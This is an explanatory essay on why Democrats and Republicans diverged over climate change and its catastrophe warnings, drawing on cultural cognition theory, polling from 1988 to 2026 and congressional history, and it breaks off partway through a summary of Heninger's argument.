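# Cultural Cognition and Partisan Polarization over Climate Catastrophe Warnings

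## Catastrophe warnings and the rival explanations of who accepted them

Cultural cognition is the thesis that people form beliefs about risk that fit the values of the groups they identify with. Its best-known application is the American dispute over climate change. Democrats and Republicans once held similar views on global warming, but by 2010 they were far apart, and in 2026 the gap is even wider. Guber (2017), in *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change*, describes how an issue that once seemed to require technical expertise now triggers familiar, stable reactions on each side.

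Discussions of the partisan gap tend to conflate three questions, which are why people came to disagree about climate change, how they receive catastrophe warnings, and whether learning more science brings the two sides closer or drives them further apart. Catastrophe warnings are public messages that stress the worst plausible outcomes rather than the most likely ones. An answer to one question may not apply to the others, since someone can accept everything in a climate textbook and still dismiss the warnings as exaggerated.

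### The tail-risk argument

A tail risk is an outcome of low or unknown probability and very large harm, such as extreme warming. The name comes from the graph of a probability distribution, where unlikely outcomes lie at the ends of the curve. The case for worrying about tail risks rests on expected loss, which is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. If warming has a 99% chance of costing the world $1 trillion and a 1% chance of costing it $200 trillion, the likely outcome contributes $0.99 trillion to the expected loss and the unlikely one contributes $2 trillion. A government that plans only for the likely outcome therefore ignores about two thirds of the expected loss.

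The economist Martin Weitzman developed the argument as it applies to climate change. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2009) held that uncertainty about how the climate system works itself thickens the tail, because prior knowledge cannot tightly limit the damage. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2011) argued that the importance of extreme outcomes depends on how fast their probability falls compared with how fast the damage rises. Weitzman illustrated this with two curves for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both gave a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C, roughly in line with the science of the time. But the chance of at least 10°C was below one in a million on the thin-tailed curve (a normal distribution) and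 1.4% on the fat-tailed one (a Pareto distribution). A seemingly minor choice of curve thus determines whether catastrophe matters in the calculation of expected damages.

Expected loss depends on the size of the damage as well as its probability. A leading economic model of the period, extended to 10°C of warming, gives a loss of 19% of world output. With growth of 2% a year for two centuries, that loss would leave the world 44 times richer than today instead of 55 times, so even a fat tail would hardly matter. Weitzman found the 19% figure unconvincing, though he granted that the model's author never meant the formula for such temperatures and that nobody knows the right number. A technical objection to the fat-tail argument is that if an extra dollar has only a limited value even to a ruined world, the fat tail no longer dominates the calculation, and under some assumptions a thin tail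 justifies more spending than a fat one.

Measurements bear directly on the claim that warming is real and caused by humans, because that claim concerns what has already happened. The tail-risk argument concerns outcomes that nobody has observed, and it also requires a value judgment about how much to pay now to insure against them. Doubt about the evidence weakens the claim of human cause, but doubt about how strongly the climate will respond raises the probability of extreme outcomes and strengthens the case for caution. Researchers therefore cannot learn how people respond to a catastrophe warning from a poll question about human cause.

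### Worldviews and the choice of dangers

Nobody can keep track of every danger, so people have to choose which ones to worry about. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), Douglas and Wildavsky, a British anthropologist and an American political scientist, argued that people choose the dangers that fit their idea of a good society. Douglas had already classified such ideas along two dimensions, group and grid. Group is how much people depend on one another and value solidarity, rather than compete and fend for themselves. Grid is how much rank, sex, colour, office or descent determines who may do what. At the low end of grid, no such classification bars anyone from any role.

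In the cultural theory of risk, values shape which dangers people believe in, because calling an activity dangerous invites restrictions on it and censure of the people who engage in it. According to Kahan's *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, individualists resist claims of environmental danger because accepting them would lead to limits on commerce and industry. Hierarchists take the same claims as accusing the people in charge of incompetence. People who are both egalitarian and solidaristic already regard commerce and industry as sources of injustice, so they readily believe that these do harm. The same person can dismiss one danger and fear another. Kahan's example is an American rancher who is unconcerned about the methane from his cows but worries a good deal that social deviance will bring disorder.

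Testing the theory requires a way to measure outlooks. Karl Dake, a student of Wildavsky's, wrote a separate scale for each one, with the awkward result that the same person could score high as a hierarchist and as an egalitarian. For such a person the theory yields no prediction. Kahan, a professor at Yale Law School, and his collaborators replaced these with two continuous scales, so that each person occupies a single point on a map:

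- The hierarchy–egalitarianism scale corresponds to grid. A sample item is "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country."
- The individualism–communitarianism scale corresponds to group. A sample item is "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives."

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, measured worldview with a short form of two scales. Each scale had six statements, three leaning each way, and people rated their agreement from one to six. The two scales together divide people into four quadrants. Disputes over climate pit hierarchical individualists, who score high on both scales, against egalitarian communitarians, who score low on both. Worldview only partly overlaps with party. The average hierarchical individualist in the 2012 sample was a slightly conservative independent who leaned Republican,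 and the average egalitarian communitarian was a slightly liberal independent who leaned Democratic.

Douglas complained that the items felt American, particularly in their picture of hierarchy. Kahan concedes this and suspects that a plain translation would work badly in Sweden or Brazil, but he replies that the questions have to suit the society under study, even if the underlying outlooks are universal. A more troubling problem is that someone who agrees with the individualism scale's statement that government interferes too much has already given an opinion about the kind of regulation that climate policy would bring. If that person then plays down climate risk, the reason may be group values or simply a dislike of regulation.

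### Polarization and partisan sorting

Polarization is a widening distance between groups on a question. Partisan sorting is a growing match between people's party and their view on an issue, whether they change their view or their party. Sorting can move the parties far apart without changing overall opinion in the country. For example, if five of ten people worry about climate change, and one worried Republican and one unworried Democrat switch parties, perhaps over abortion or taxes, the share of Democrats who worry rises and the share of Republicans who worry falls, but five of the ten still worry.

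| | Democrats | Republicans | Share worried in each party | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3 worried, 2 unworried | 2 worried, 3 unworried | 60% and 40% | 20 points |
| After | 4 worried, 1 unworried | 1 worried, 4 unworried | 80% and 20% | 60 points |

The partisan gap has tripled, but five in ten people still worry, and nobody has changed their mind about the climate. The same thing can happen without anyone switching parties either, if worried Republicans and unworried Democrats die and younger voters whose views better match their parties replace them.

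Fiorina, in *The Political Parties Have Sorted*, distinguishes sorting from polarization, which he defines more narrowly as the emptying of the electorate's middle. He uses hypothetical numbers to show that polarization can happen without sorting: all the moderates move to one camp or the other, yet each party keeps the same 30% minority wing. Government Executive's *What If the Pundits Are Right After All* (2013) carries a reply to Fiorina that treats sorting and polarization as two sides of one phenomenon. The distinction matters for climate opinion because a poll can show a wide party gap without showing how it arose. To find out, researchers need to track the country's overall level of concern over time and, ideally, interview the same people repeatedly.

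### Five explanations of the divide

The conventional explanation is that people know too little science. Kahan and colleagues, who reject this explanation, call it the science comprehension thesis. It holds that most people lack climate scientists' knowledge and habits of reasoning. They rely instead on quick intuitive judgments, which make them worry more about vivid dangers such as terrorism than about remote ones such as a warming climate. If so, concern should rise with scientific knowledge and numerical skill. Ignorance alone would leave both parties equally unworried, so it cannot explain a gap between them. Proponents of the thesis add that people who cannot weigh the evidence themselves conform to their group as a shortcut. If they are right, the gap should shrink as knowledge grows.

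Identity-protective reasoning means crediting or dismissing evidence to keep one's standing in a group. It is a form of motivated reasoning, in which people aim for a wanted conclusion rather than an accurate one. Kahan and colleagues explain the motive by what a person stands to lose. An oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries aloud about the climate may lose friends, and so may a Boston English professor who calls the scientific consensus a hoax, while neither one's opinion affects the climate. Reasoning this way is sensible for each person but harmful to everyone collectively. The thesis predicts that values will divide people more than knowledge does. It also suggests that able reasoners will disagree most, because they are better at finding support for their side and explaining away the rest. Kahan and colleagues found that pattern in their 2012 survey, but they offered this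 explanation provisionally and called for experiments to test it.

Political scientists offer an explanation that does not depend on such a motive. Few people have the time or training to judge climate models, so they rely on the judgment of someone they trust, and Guber argues that party is among the most stable and pervasive guides they have. An elite cue is a signal from a politician, party or prominent commentator about what people on a given side think. A voter can follow such a cue in good faith. An out-group cue, which comes from the other party, can push people away from the position it endorses. If cues drive opinion, leaders should divide before voters do. The gap should also be widest among the well informed, because people who pay no attention to politics never receive the cues. This prediction follows from the link between sorting and political information that Guber (2013) proposed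 in *A Cooling Climate for Change*.

Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, argue that people disbelieve in a problem because they dislike its remedy. Someone who dislikes regulation hears that climate change calls for a great deal of it, and comes to doubt that the problem exists. In Duke University's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014), Campbell says, "The cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem." This is close to what Douglas and Wildavsky wrote about individualists and commerce. Unlike identity protection, solution aversion would affect even a person with no peers to offend. Liberals should show it too, on subjects where they dislike the usual remedy.

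The last explanation is expressive responding, which means giving survey answers that signal loyalty to one's side instead of answers one sincerely believes. A Republican who privately thinks warming is dangerous may tell a pollster that it poses no risk, because any other answer feels like a concession to Democrats. A Democrat may overstate alarm for the same reason. Part of the partisan gap would then exist only in the polls. The gap should shrink when researchers give people a reason to answer honestly, and should be smaller in private decisions where a mistaken belief costs money.

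These accounts also differ over what a catastrophe warning should do.

| Explanation | What should narrow the gap | Expected effect of a catastrophe warning |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge | Teaching the science | More concern on both sides, especially among people who knew least |
| Identity-protective reasoning | The same evidence from someone who shares the listener's values | Resistance, if listeners take the warning as an attack on their group |
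| Elite cues | Agreement between party leaders | Depends on which party's leaders endorse it |
| Dislike of the remedies | The same evidence with a remedy that sceptics like | More disbelief, if a larger danger implies more regulation |
| Insincere answers | Payment for correct answers, or a request for honesty | Different survey answers, with little change in belief |

Some of the evidence will fit more than one row. A survey in which the best-informed people disagree most would count against lack of knowledge as an explanation, but identity protection and elite cues both predict that result. Probably only a study that varies the messenger or the party label could separate them. Different explanations may also apply at different stages. Dislike of regulation might explain why politicians first took sides, and trust in those politicians might explain why voters followed. If so, it matters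 a great deal whether politicians took sides before voters did.

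## What polls show about when the parties separated, 1988 to 2026

Few Americans had heard of global warming before the hot summer of 1988. In 1989, the polling company Gallup began asking how much people worried about it. There is little early polling data by party, and one compilation of twenty years of polls, discussed at Big Think, has no party breakdown. Much more data is available from 2001, but dating the split still requires separating questions about warming, its cause and its danger.

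### Small gaps in the 1990s

Guber compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 that asked people how much they personally worried about six environmental problems, including global warming, air pollution and the loss of rainforests. Democrats and Republicans gave virtually the same answers in 1990. By 2000 Republicans had begun to worry less, and by 2010 the parties clearly differed on all six problems, most of all on global warming. Guber also added up each person's six answers to give a score from 0 to 18. Among people of the same age, education, income, race and sex, a liberal Democrat scored about 1 point higher than a conservative Republican in 1990, 2.1 points higher in 2000 and 4.5 points higher in 2010.

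The autumn of 1997 offers a closer look at the start of the split. The Clinton administration was campaigning for the Kyoto treaty on greenhouse gas emissions, and television stories about global warming on four networks rose from 12 in July to September to 224 in October to December. Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser (2000), in *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming*, surveyed 688 adults just before the campaign and another 725 just after it. The share who had given the issue at least a moderate amount of thought rose from 54% to 65%, but average opinion hardly changed. Before the debate, 77% thought the world had probably been warming, compared with 79% afterwards. The share who expected climate change to be a very or extremely serious national problem went from 33% to 32%.

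Self-described strong Democrats and strong Republicans moved further apart. The share of these Democrats who said warming had been happening rose from 73% to 87%, while the Republican share stayed at about 68%, so the gap grew from 5 points to 18. The gap on whether warming would happen in the future grew from 9 points to 22 because the Republican share fell from 66% to 55%. The gap grew less on two policy questions, about limiting pollution by American businesses and by countries that receive American aid.

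This evidence is weaker than its frequent citation suggests. Each survey reached only about 70 to 115 strong partisans on each side, so a 13-point change in the gap has a margin of error of roughly 18 points. All four gaps widened, which adds some support, but the same people answered all four questions, so the results are not independent. The split also had not spread far beyond committed partisans. Guber reports that in 1998, 46% of all Democrats and 47% of all Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun.

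In *American Opinion on Global Warming*, a summary of the same surveys in the magazine *Resources*, Krosnick and his co-authors traced most of the widening to people who said they knew little or nothing about the issue. Among them, the gap on whether warming had been happening grew from 1 point to 20, while among people who said they knew more it grew from 9 to 11. By 2010 the pattern had reversed, and Guber found the widest gap among people who said they understood the issue well, as the elite-cue explanation predicts. Perhaps people with few opinions of their own were the first to follow their party's leaders in 1997, but the subgroups are too small to be strong evidence of this.

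### The widening from 2001 to 2010

*The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011) analysed ten Gallup polls of at least 1,000 adults each, taken every March from 2001 to 2010. The gap between Democrats and Republicans on whether the effects of global warming had already begun grew from 11 points to 41, and the gap between liberals and conservatives grew from 18 to 44.

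In the yearly figures, the two parties moved at different times. Democrats rose from 60% in 2001 to 76% in 2008. Republicans slipped from 49% to 42% by 2003 and then stayed between 41% and 46% for five years. They then fell sharply, from 42% in March 2008 to 32% in March 2009 and 29% in March 2010. Democrats fell only from 76% to 70% over those two years.

These dates rule out some simple explanations. Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth*, the best-known catastrophe warning of the decade, opened in May 2006. Democrats had already risen from 57% to 70% in the previous two years, and Republicans stood at 45% in March 2006 and 46% in March 2007, so the film produced no immediate Republican backlash on this question. The leak of climate scientists' emails in late 2009 came after most of the Republican fall. But the dates cannot identify the cause, because the financial crisis struck, Barack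 Obama won the presidency, and a Democratic administration that favoured climate legislation took office between the polls of March 2008 and March 2009. There is some evidence for the recession as an explanation, since belief fell in both parties and Guber found that worry about air and water pollution declined at the same time. However, the recession would not explain why Republican belief failed to recover when the economy did.

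McCright and Dunlap also checked whether the gap widened only because the makeup of each party had changed. After they controlled for ideology, education, income, age, race, sex, churchgoing and sympathy for the environmental movement, the influence of party still grew over the decade on all four questions they examined: whether the effects of global warming had begun, whether humans were the main cause, how much people worried, and whether they felt personally threatened. Their party model held the influence of ideology fixed over time, so some of the growth they attribute to party may be due to ideology.

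American politics was becoming more partisan on many subjects in these years, which can explain part of the climate gap, but something about this issue made the gap larger. Guber compared issues using Gallup's 2010 questions about how much people worried about nearly a dozen national problems, including unemployment, health care, terrorism and illegal immigration. Of these problems, the parties differed most on the quality of the environment, with only illegal immigration coming close. They differed even more on global warming. AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan* also concludes that the environment divides Americans more than other issues do.

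### Democrats move again, 2010 to 2026

Since 2010 the gap has kept growing, mostly because Democrats have become more convinced and more worried. In Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* (2026), 82% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans say the effects of global warming have begun. The Republican figure is almost the same as in 2010, though the comparison is approximate because the two analyses may differ in how they count independents who lean toward a party. Even so, any further drop among Republicans on this question was probably small.

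Gallup's figures on the cause of warming go back to 2001, when 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans blamed pollution from human activities more than natural changes. In 2026 the figures are 90% and 28%, so the gap has grown from 20 points to 62.

Worry about global warming has followed a similar pattern. An average of 49% of Democrats worried "a great deal" about it between 2009 and 2016, and the average has been 69% since 2017. Over the same periods, the average rose from 29% to 45% among independents and fell from 15% to 11% among Republicans, with a record low of 6% in 2026. So few Republicans now worry a great deal that the gap between the parties can widen much further only if more Democrats do.

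In *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change*, Kennedy and Pula (2026) report a Pew Research Center survey of 3,524 adults, taken in the same month as Gallup's. Pew found that 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans think the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity, compared with 66% and 20% in 2016. Once again, nearly all the change was among Democrats.

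| Period | Question | Democrats | Republicans | Main movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1997 to early 1998 | Warming has been happening, strong partisans only (Krosnick and colleagues) | 73% to 87% | 68% to 69% | Democrats up |
| Autumn 1997 to early 1998 | Warming will happen, strong partisans only (Krosnick and colleagues) | 75% to 77% | 66% to 55% | Republicans down |
| 2001 to 2008 | Effects have begun (McCright and Dunlap) | 60% to 76% | 49% to 42% | Democrats up |
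| 2008 to 2010 | Effects have begun (McCright and Dunlap) | 76% to 70% | 42% to 29% | Republicans down |
| 2010 to 2026 | Effects have begun (McCright and Dunlap; Gallup) | 70% to 82% | 29% to 28% | Democrats up |
| 2009–16 to 2017–26 | Worry a great deal, average (Gallup) | 49% to 69% | 15% to 11% | Democrats up |
| 2016 to 2026 | Humans are the main cause (Kennedy and Pula) | 66% to 75% | 20% to 21% | Democrats up |

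In polls taken the same month, Gallup found that 64% of Americans accept human causation, while Pew found 48%. Gallup offers two causes, human pollution or natural changes. *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* (Branch, 2026) gives Pew's full question, which also includes the answer that there is no solid evidence of warming. In Pew's poll, 12% chose that answer and another 17% were not sure. Comparing Gallup's 64% with an earlier Pew figure would wrongly suggest that belief had surged.

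The wording affects the party gap too. In Pew's survey, 68% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans say climate change is doing a great deal or quite a bit of harm to people in the United States, a gap of 46 points. The gap is 56 points on whether the federal government is doing too little about climate change (87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans), but only 38 points on support for taking part in international climate efforts (92% and 54%). Answers to the question about the government also depend on who is in office. Democrats were less likely to say "too little" under Biden than they are under Trump.

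The rise in Democratic worry since 2017 is as hard to explain from trends alone as the Republican fall of 2008 to 2010. Donald Trump took office in January 2017 and began reversing climate policy. That year was also one of three in which a solid majority of Americans told Gallup they had noticed an unusually warm winter, and in all three the share who worried a great deal was at least five points higher than the year before. Either event could have started the rise, though a warm winter could not have kept worry high for a decade.

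### Changing minds or changing parties

The Sightline Institute, a think tank, has argued that people who believed in global warming gradually left the Republican Party, and that typical Republicans did not change their minds. Over 25 years, these departures could have greatly widened the gap between the parties. The share of Americans who blame human activity for warming was 61% in 2001 and is 64% in 2026. Partisan sorting alone would widen the gap between the parties while keeping the national figure steady.

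The average would also stay steady if Democrats and Republicans changed their minds in opposite directions. But it fell to 50% in 2010 and then recovered, and party switching alone cannot change the average. Switching also doesn't easily explain the sudden drop among Republicans. The share of Republicans who thought the effects had begun fell from 42% to 32% in a year. For departures alone to cause that, more than a third of the Republicans who held this view would have had to leave the party in that year. If they had become Democrats, the share of Democrats who held it should have risen, but it fell by 8 points. Many Republicans probably changed their minds, at least in 2008 and 2009.

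Trend polls question new people each time, and *Stability and Instability in Individual Beliefs about Climate Change* points out that their stable averages can hide a good deal of individual change. A panel survey can reveal that change because it questions the same people again. In *What Causes People to Change Their Opinion About Climate Change?*, Palm, Lewis and Feng (2017) used a national panel of 9,500 people who answered the same question in 2010 and 2014. The five possible answers ranged from climate change being a serious problem that needs immediate action to its not occurring at all. About 85% of the panel kept the same party affiliation, and Palm and colleagues analyzed those people separately, which excludes the effects of party switching.

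People who said in 2010 that more research was needed, and who had changed their minds by 2014, mostly moved toward their party's usual view. Of the Republicans who gave that answer in 2010, 38% had come to think climate change was exaggerated or not happening, and 11% that it called for action. Of the Democrats, 12% had become sceptical and 49% had come to favour action. Republicans who followed public affairs closely were especially likely to grow more sceptical. Hot summers, droughts and natural disasters in a person's county had no detectable effect, and warm winters had only a slight one.

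Palm and colleagues take this as strong evidence of motivated reasoning, but the case is weaker than it looks because some people answer survey questions inconsistently. A Republican who has been sceptical all along might choose "more research" one year and "exaggerated" four years later, and so look like a convert. Net movement toward the party line was also small. The group sizes in the paper imply that among Republicans who stayed Republican, the sceptical share rose from 57% to 61%, while the share who wanted action was 14% in both years. Among Democrats who stayed Democrats, the share who wanted action rose from 91% to 92%. So some conversion took place, but most of the individual changes cancelled out. The panel also begins in 2010, after the Republican fall, so it cannot show how that fall happened.

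A second panel suggests that Republican opinion is less settled than the flat trend lines imply. Jenkins-Smith, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Partisan asymmetry in temporal stability of climate change beliefs*, surveyed Oklahoma residents every three months from 2014 to 2018 and found that people on the right changed their beliefs much more than people on the left. Oklahoma is only one state, and a conservative, oil-producing one, but Pew's national figures hint at the same pattern. The share of Republicans who blame human activity has stayed between 19% and 24% since 2016, while the share who say there is no solid evidence of warming went from 25% in 2018 to 37% in 2019 and 18% in 2022. Many Republicans seem more certain that humans are not to blame than they are about whether the earth is warming.

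As younger voters replace older ones, the gap between the parties should, for now, be narrowing. Kennedy and Pula found that 39% of Republicans under 30 think humans are the main cause of warming, compared with 8% of those aged 65 and over, while Democrats' views differ little by age. *Younger Americans are less politically polarized than older Americans about climate policies*, which draws on national election surveys from 1982 to 2020, finds a similar age difference on policy. The gap may not narrow if these young Republicans grow more sceptical with age or leave the party.

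## Decisions by politicians and campaigners, 1988 to 2010

If people took their views on climate change from their parties, politicians should have divided before voters did. Politicians did divide first on the environment in general. The League of Conservation Voters, an American campaign group, scores members of Congress from 0 to 100 on their environmental votes. Karol (2018), in *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues*, found that Democrats already scored somewhat higher than Republicans in 1969–70, the first Congress with scores, and that the gap grew gradually in both chambers for more than four decades.

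When global warming became a national issue, some leading Republicans promised to act on it. Jeffrey Heninger (2024) argues in *Environmentalism's Partisanship* that the party could have continued to support action. He blames the partisan split on particular people's choices, above all environmentalists' decision to ally with Democrats. The events of 1988 to 2010 support his argument in some ways but also raise serious problems for it.

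### Republican support and its conditions, 1988 to 1992

In June 1988 James Hansen, who directed a NASA climate laboratory, told a Senate committee that the greenhouse effect was already changing the climate. Hansen (1988), in *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, gave a figure of 99% only for the claim that the warming trend was real, since warming as large as that of the previous 30 years had about a 1% probability of arising by chance. He expressed "a high degree of confidence" that greenhouse gases had caused the trend, but gave no number. Later accounts applied the 99% to the human cause, including both the conservative Heritage Foundation's *Global Warming* (1990), which was critical of Hansen, and Columbia Magazine's *Hansen to Congress*, which was admiring.

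The Heritage paper, which was critical of Hansen, also described him as predicting a global environmental catastrophe. This made his warning sound more catastrophic than it had in his spoken statement to the committee. In that statement, he estimated that Washington would have hot summers in 55% to 70% of years by the 1990s, up from one year in three between 1950 and 1980, and he declined to blame the greenhouse effect for any particular drought.

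The testimony made the front page of the New York Times. According to Grist's *A Climate Hero*, 68% of people surveyed in the following months had heard of the greenhouse effect, up from 38% in 1981, and members of Congress had introduced 32 climate-related bills by the end of the year. Republicans also supported action. George H. W. Bush, then running for president, promised to rally other countries against global warming. Claudine Schneider, a Republican congresswoman from Rhode Island, argued for it in *Changing Our Ways or Changing the Earth's Climate* (1989). Newt Gingrich, who later led the Republicans to control of the House, cosponsored the Global Warming Prevention Act of 1989, which never left committee. Two decades later, *Gingrich Cosponsored 1989 Climate Change Bill With Pelosi*, an article in the right-wing John Birch Society's magazine The New American, brought up the bill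 as something Republican voters would dislike.

Agreement peaked with the United Nations climate convention of 1992. Industrialised countries said they would aim to hold their greenhouse gas emissions in 2000 at the 1990 level, but the Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change Treaty* explains that they accepted no binding targets or timetables. The Bush administration had insisted on this. The Senate approved the convention on 7 October by a standing vote, so individual votes were not recorded. Six days later, Bush announced that the United States was the first industrialised nation to ratify it (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1992).

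The speeches that day show how little the parties had agreed on. In the U.S. Senate's *Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1992), a transcript of the debate, Mitch McConnell of Kentucky supported the convention only after the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee had assured him that any binding targets would come back to the Senate for approval. He also said there was no conclusive evidence of significant long-term warming. Trent Lott of Mississippi praised the convention for not committing the country to any specific action. He cited a forecast that carbon taxes high enough to keep carbon dioxide emissions in 2000 at their 1988 level would eliminate more than 560,000 jobs. Claiborne Pell, a Democrat, called the convention a first step and wanted negotiations on binding targets to begin at once. McConnell and Lott both later led the Senate Republicans. Their votes are good evidence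 that Republicans would accept a climate treaty in 1992, but not that they would have accepted limits on emissions.

### The energy tax and Kyoto

Al Gore became more closely identified with climate change than any other politician. As a student he had taken classes from Roger Revelle, one of the first scientists to study global warming, and as a congressman he led hearings against the Reagan administration's cuts to climate research. His 1992 book *Earth in the Balance* described industrial civilisation as colliding violently with the planet's ecological system. That same year he became Bill Clinton's running mate. From then on, the country's best-known source of catastrophe warnings was also a national leader of the Democratic Party.

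In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a tax on energy, measured in British thermal units (BTUs). The tax was poorly designed for limiting warming because it exempted wind, solar and geothermal power but covered nuclear and hydroelectric power, which also produce electricity without burning fossil fuels. Industries demanded exemptions, each exemption encouraged other industries to ask, and Congress settled for a small increase in the gasoline tax. Supporters of the BTU tax then did badly in the 1994 election, when Republicans won the House for the first time in 40 years. Gun control and Newt Gingrich's decision to run a national campaign also mattered, so we cannot conclude from the result that voters were rejecting climate policy. Republican politicians may still have learned from it that opposing energy taxes was safe and probably helped them politically.

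By 1997 the administration was negotiating a treaty with binding limits, to be signed in Kyoto that December. Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska, sponsored a resolution rejecting any treaty that would bind the United States but not developing countries, or that would seriously harm the American economy. It had 65 cosponsors, and the Senate passed it unanimously in July.

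The vote was unanimous, but Byrd and Hagel disagreed about whether climate change was a real threat. Byrd thought it was, and that the treaty would hurt American industry while failing to deal with it. In the debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), Hagel said that scientists had not come close to establishing that there was a problem, and he quoted several who were sceptical of catastrophic warming. He also noted that the main union federation, the Farm Bureau and the manufacturers' association all opposed the draft treaty. Opposition to the treaty therefore crossed party and class lines in 1997, when prominent Republicans were already disputing the science.

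The administration went ahead anyway. Gore flew to Kyoto on the last day to rescue the talks, and the resulting protocol set no limits for developing countries. In *Global Climate Change* (Byrd 1998), a speech on the outcome, Byrd noted that a Senate monitoring group chaired by Hagel had attended the negotiations, so the negotiators must have known the Senate's conditions. Clinton signed the protocol but never submitted it for approval, which would have required two thirds of a Senate that had just opposed such a treaty without a dissenting vote.

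Krosnick and colleagues found that strong Democrats and strong Republicans among the public moved apart during the autumn 1997 campaign for the Kyoto treaty. McConnell had questioned the evidence in the Senate five years earlier, and Hagel had done so that July. The sequence fits the explanation that partisans took their cues from politicians, but does not prove it, because strong partisans who disliked taxes and regulation could have reached the same view of Kyoto on their own.

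### Republicans on both sides, 2001 to 2010

George W. Bush abandoned Kyoto in March 2001, in a letter to Hagel and three other Republican senators, but his party was still divided on climate policy. John McCain, who had run against Bush for the 2000 nomination, joined the Democrat Joe Lieberman in proposing a cap-and-trade system, in which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. The Senate rejected their bill by 55 votes to 43 in 2003, with six Republicans in favour and ten Democrats against. It rejected a revised version by a wider margin in 2005. In California, the Republican governor Arnold Schwarzenegger also introduced a cap-and-trade system.

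Heninger's *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship* describes Gore's 2006 film as a point when more Democrats became activists and Republicans grew more sceptical, though Republican belief did not fall at once. In 2008 both presidential nominees, McCain and Barack Obama, favoured cap and trade. The large drop in Republican belief came between March 2008 and March 2009, so it began while the party's nominee was calling for limits on emissions. If Republicans had simply been following their nominee, their belief should not have fallen. They may have been following other Republicans, or reacting against a new Democratic president whose programme included cap and trade.

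In June 2009 the House voted 219 to 212 to pass a cap-and-trade bill sponsored by two Democrats, Henry Waxman and Edward Markey. Eight Republicans voted for it, and it would have failed without them because more than one in six Democrats voted against it. In *US Partisan Polarization on Climate Change*, Egan and Mullin (2023) write that the Democratic opposition came from members with ties to labour and members from districts that depended on carbon-intensive industry. In the Senate, the bill's supporters worked as hard to persuade doubtful Democrats as to persuade Republicans, and the bill died in 2010 without a final vote.

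That June, Bob Inglis, a conservative Republican congressman from South Carolina, lost his primary runoff by more than two to one. He had once dismissed climate change but later changed his mind, and although he voted against Waxman–Markey, he proposed a carbon tax that would fund payroll tax cuts. His defeat has become the standard example of the political risk Republicans face in taking climate change seriously. He had also voted for the 2008 bank rescue and opposed sending more troops to Iraq, and either could have cost him votes that year. Five of the eight Republicans who had voted for Waxman–Markey won re-election to the House in November, mostly in more moderate districts than his. His loss is therefore better evidence that the subject had become risky in a very conservative district than that the whole party punished members for it. By this time, politicians were influencing voters'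 views, and voters were also limiting what politicians could safely say.

### How each party talked about climate in Congress

Votes on climate bills were rare, but members of Congress could talk about the subject at any time. For *Time to Wake Up*, Guber, Bohr and Dunlap (2020) collected every floor speech from 1996 to 2015 that mentioned climate change, global warming or greenhouse gases, then discarded those with only one mention, which left 2,727. A computer program grouped words that tended to occur in the same speeches into 18 topics. The researchers read the 50 speeches that best represented each topic before naming it.

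Speeches were most frequent in both chambers from 2007 to 2009. The busiest week came in June 2008, when the Senate debated a cap-and-trade bill from Lieberman and John Warner, a Virginia Republican. Gasoline was approaching $4 a gallon, and Democrats, unwilling to defend a bill that would raise energy costs, stayed largely silent while Republicans attacked it. Much the same happened with Waxman–Markey. People who followed these debates would have heard far more from Republicans about the policy's cost than from Democrats about why that cost was justified.

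Over the two decades, Republicans also gave much more of their attention than Democrats did to cap and trade, international agreements, energy production and attacks on climate science, while Democrats gave more to extreme weather, public health and clean energy jobs. Few Republicans talked about extreme weather at all. The parties were closer in how much they discussed melting ice and rising seas, largely because of a small group of Republicans, most prominently Wayne Gilchrest and Roscoe Bartlett of Maryland, a state with an eroding coast. So when Republican voters heard a warning of climate disaster from Congress, it usually came from a Democrat.

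Some Republicans mocked the warnings and the people who gave them. After a cold winter, Ted Poe of Texas ridiculed Gore and the "Warmers" for claiming that everyone was going to perish, and called the groundhog a better forecaster. Jim Inhofe of Oklahoma, the party's most vocal critic of climate policy, was unusually direct about cost. Looking back on Kyoto, he said that everyone had supported action on warming "until we realized what the cost would be." He called warming a hoax and added that "even if it is not, we couldn't do it." His remarks show the same link between disliking the remedy and doubting the problem that Campbell and Kay proposed for ordinary people. But speeches are weak evidence of motive, and a senator from an oil state had other reasons to say this.

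In 1996 the parties' estimated attention to each topic overlapped, and it separated afterward. The overlap does not establish that Republicans and Democrats in Congress talked about climate in the same way until the late 1990s. Estimates of this kind are least certain at the start and end of a series, and the speeches in the dataset begin three years after the BTU tax and four after McConnell and Lott spoke. Guber and colleagues also warn that the method measures patterns of words and cannot show what anyone believes. Democrats who rebutted attacks on climate science used much the same vocabulary as the attackers, so the program classified part of their speeches as denial.

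### Whether the split was avoidable

Heninger's argument has three parts:

- Partisanship was contingent. The environment divides Americans more than most other issues do, more than it divides people in other countries, and more than it did in the 1980s. Republicans already favoured small government under Reagan, so that belief cannot explain a change that came later.
- Environmentalists and climate scientists allied with Democrats in the 1980s and early 1990s, while Republicans and conservative think tanks were still open to persuasion. They made no serious effort to find a Republican counterpart to Gore.
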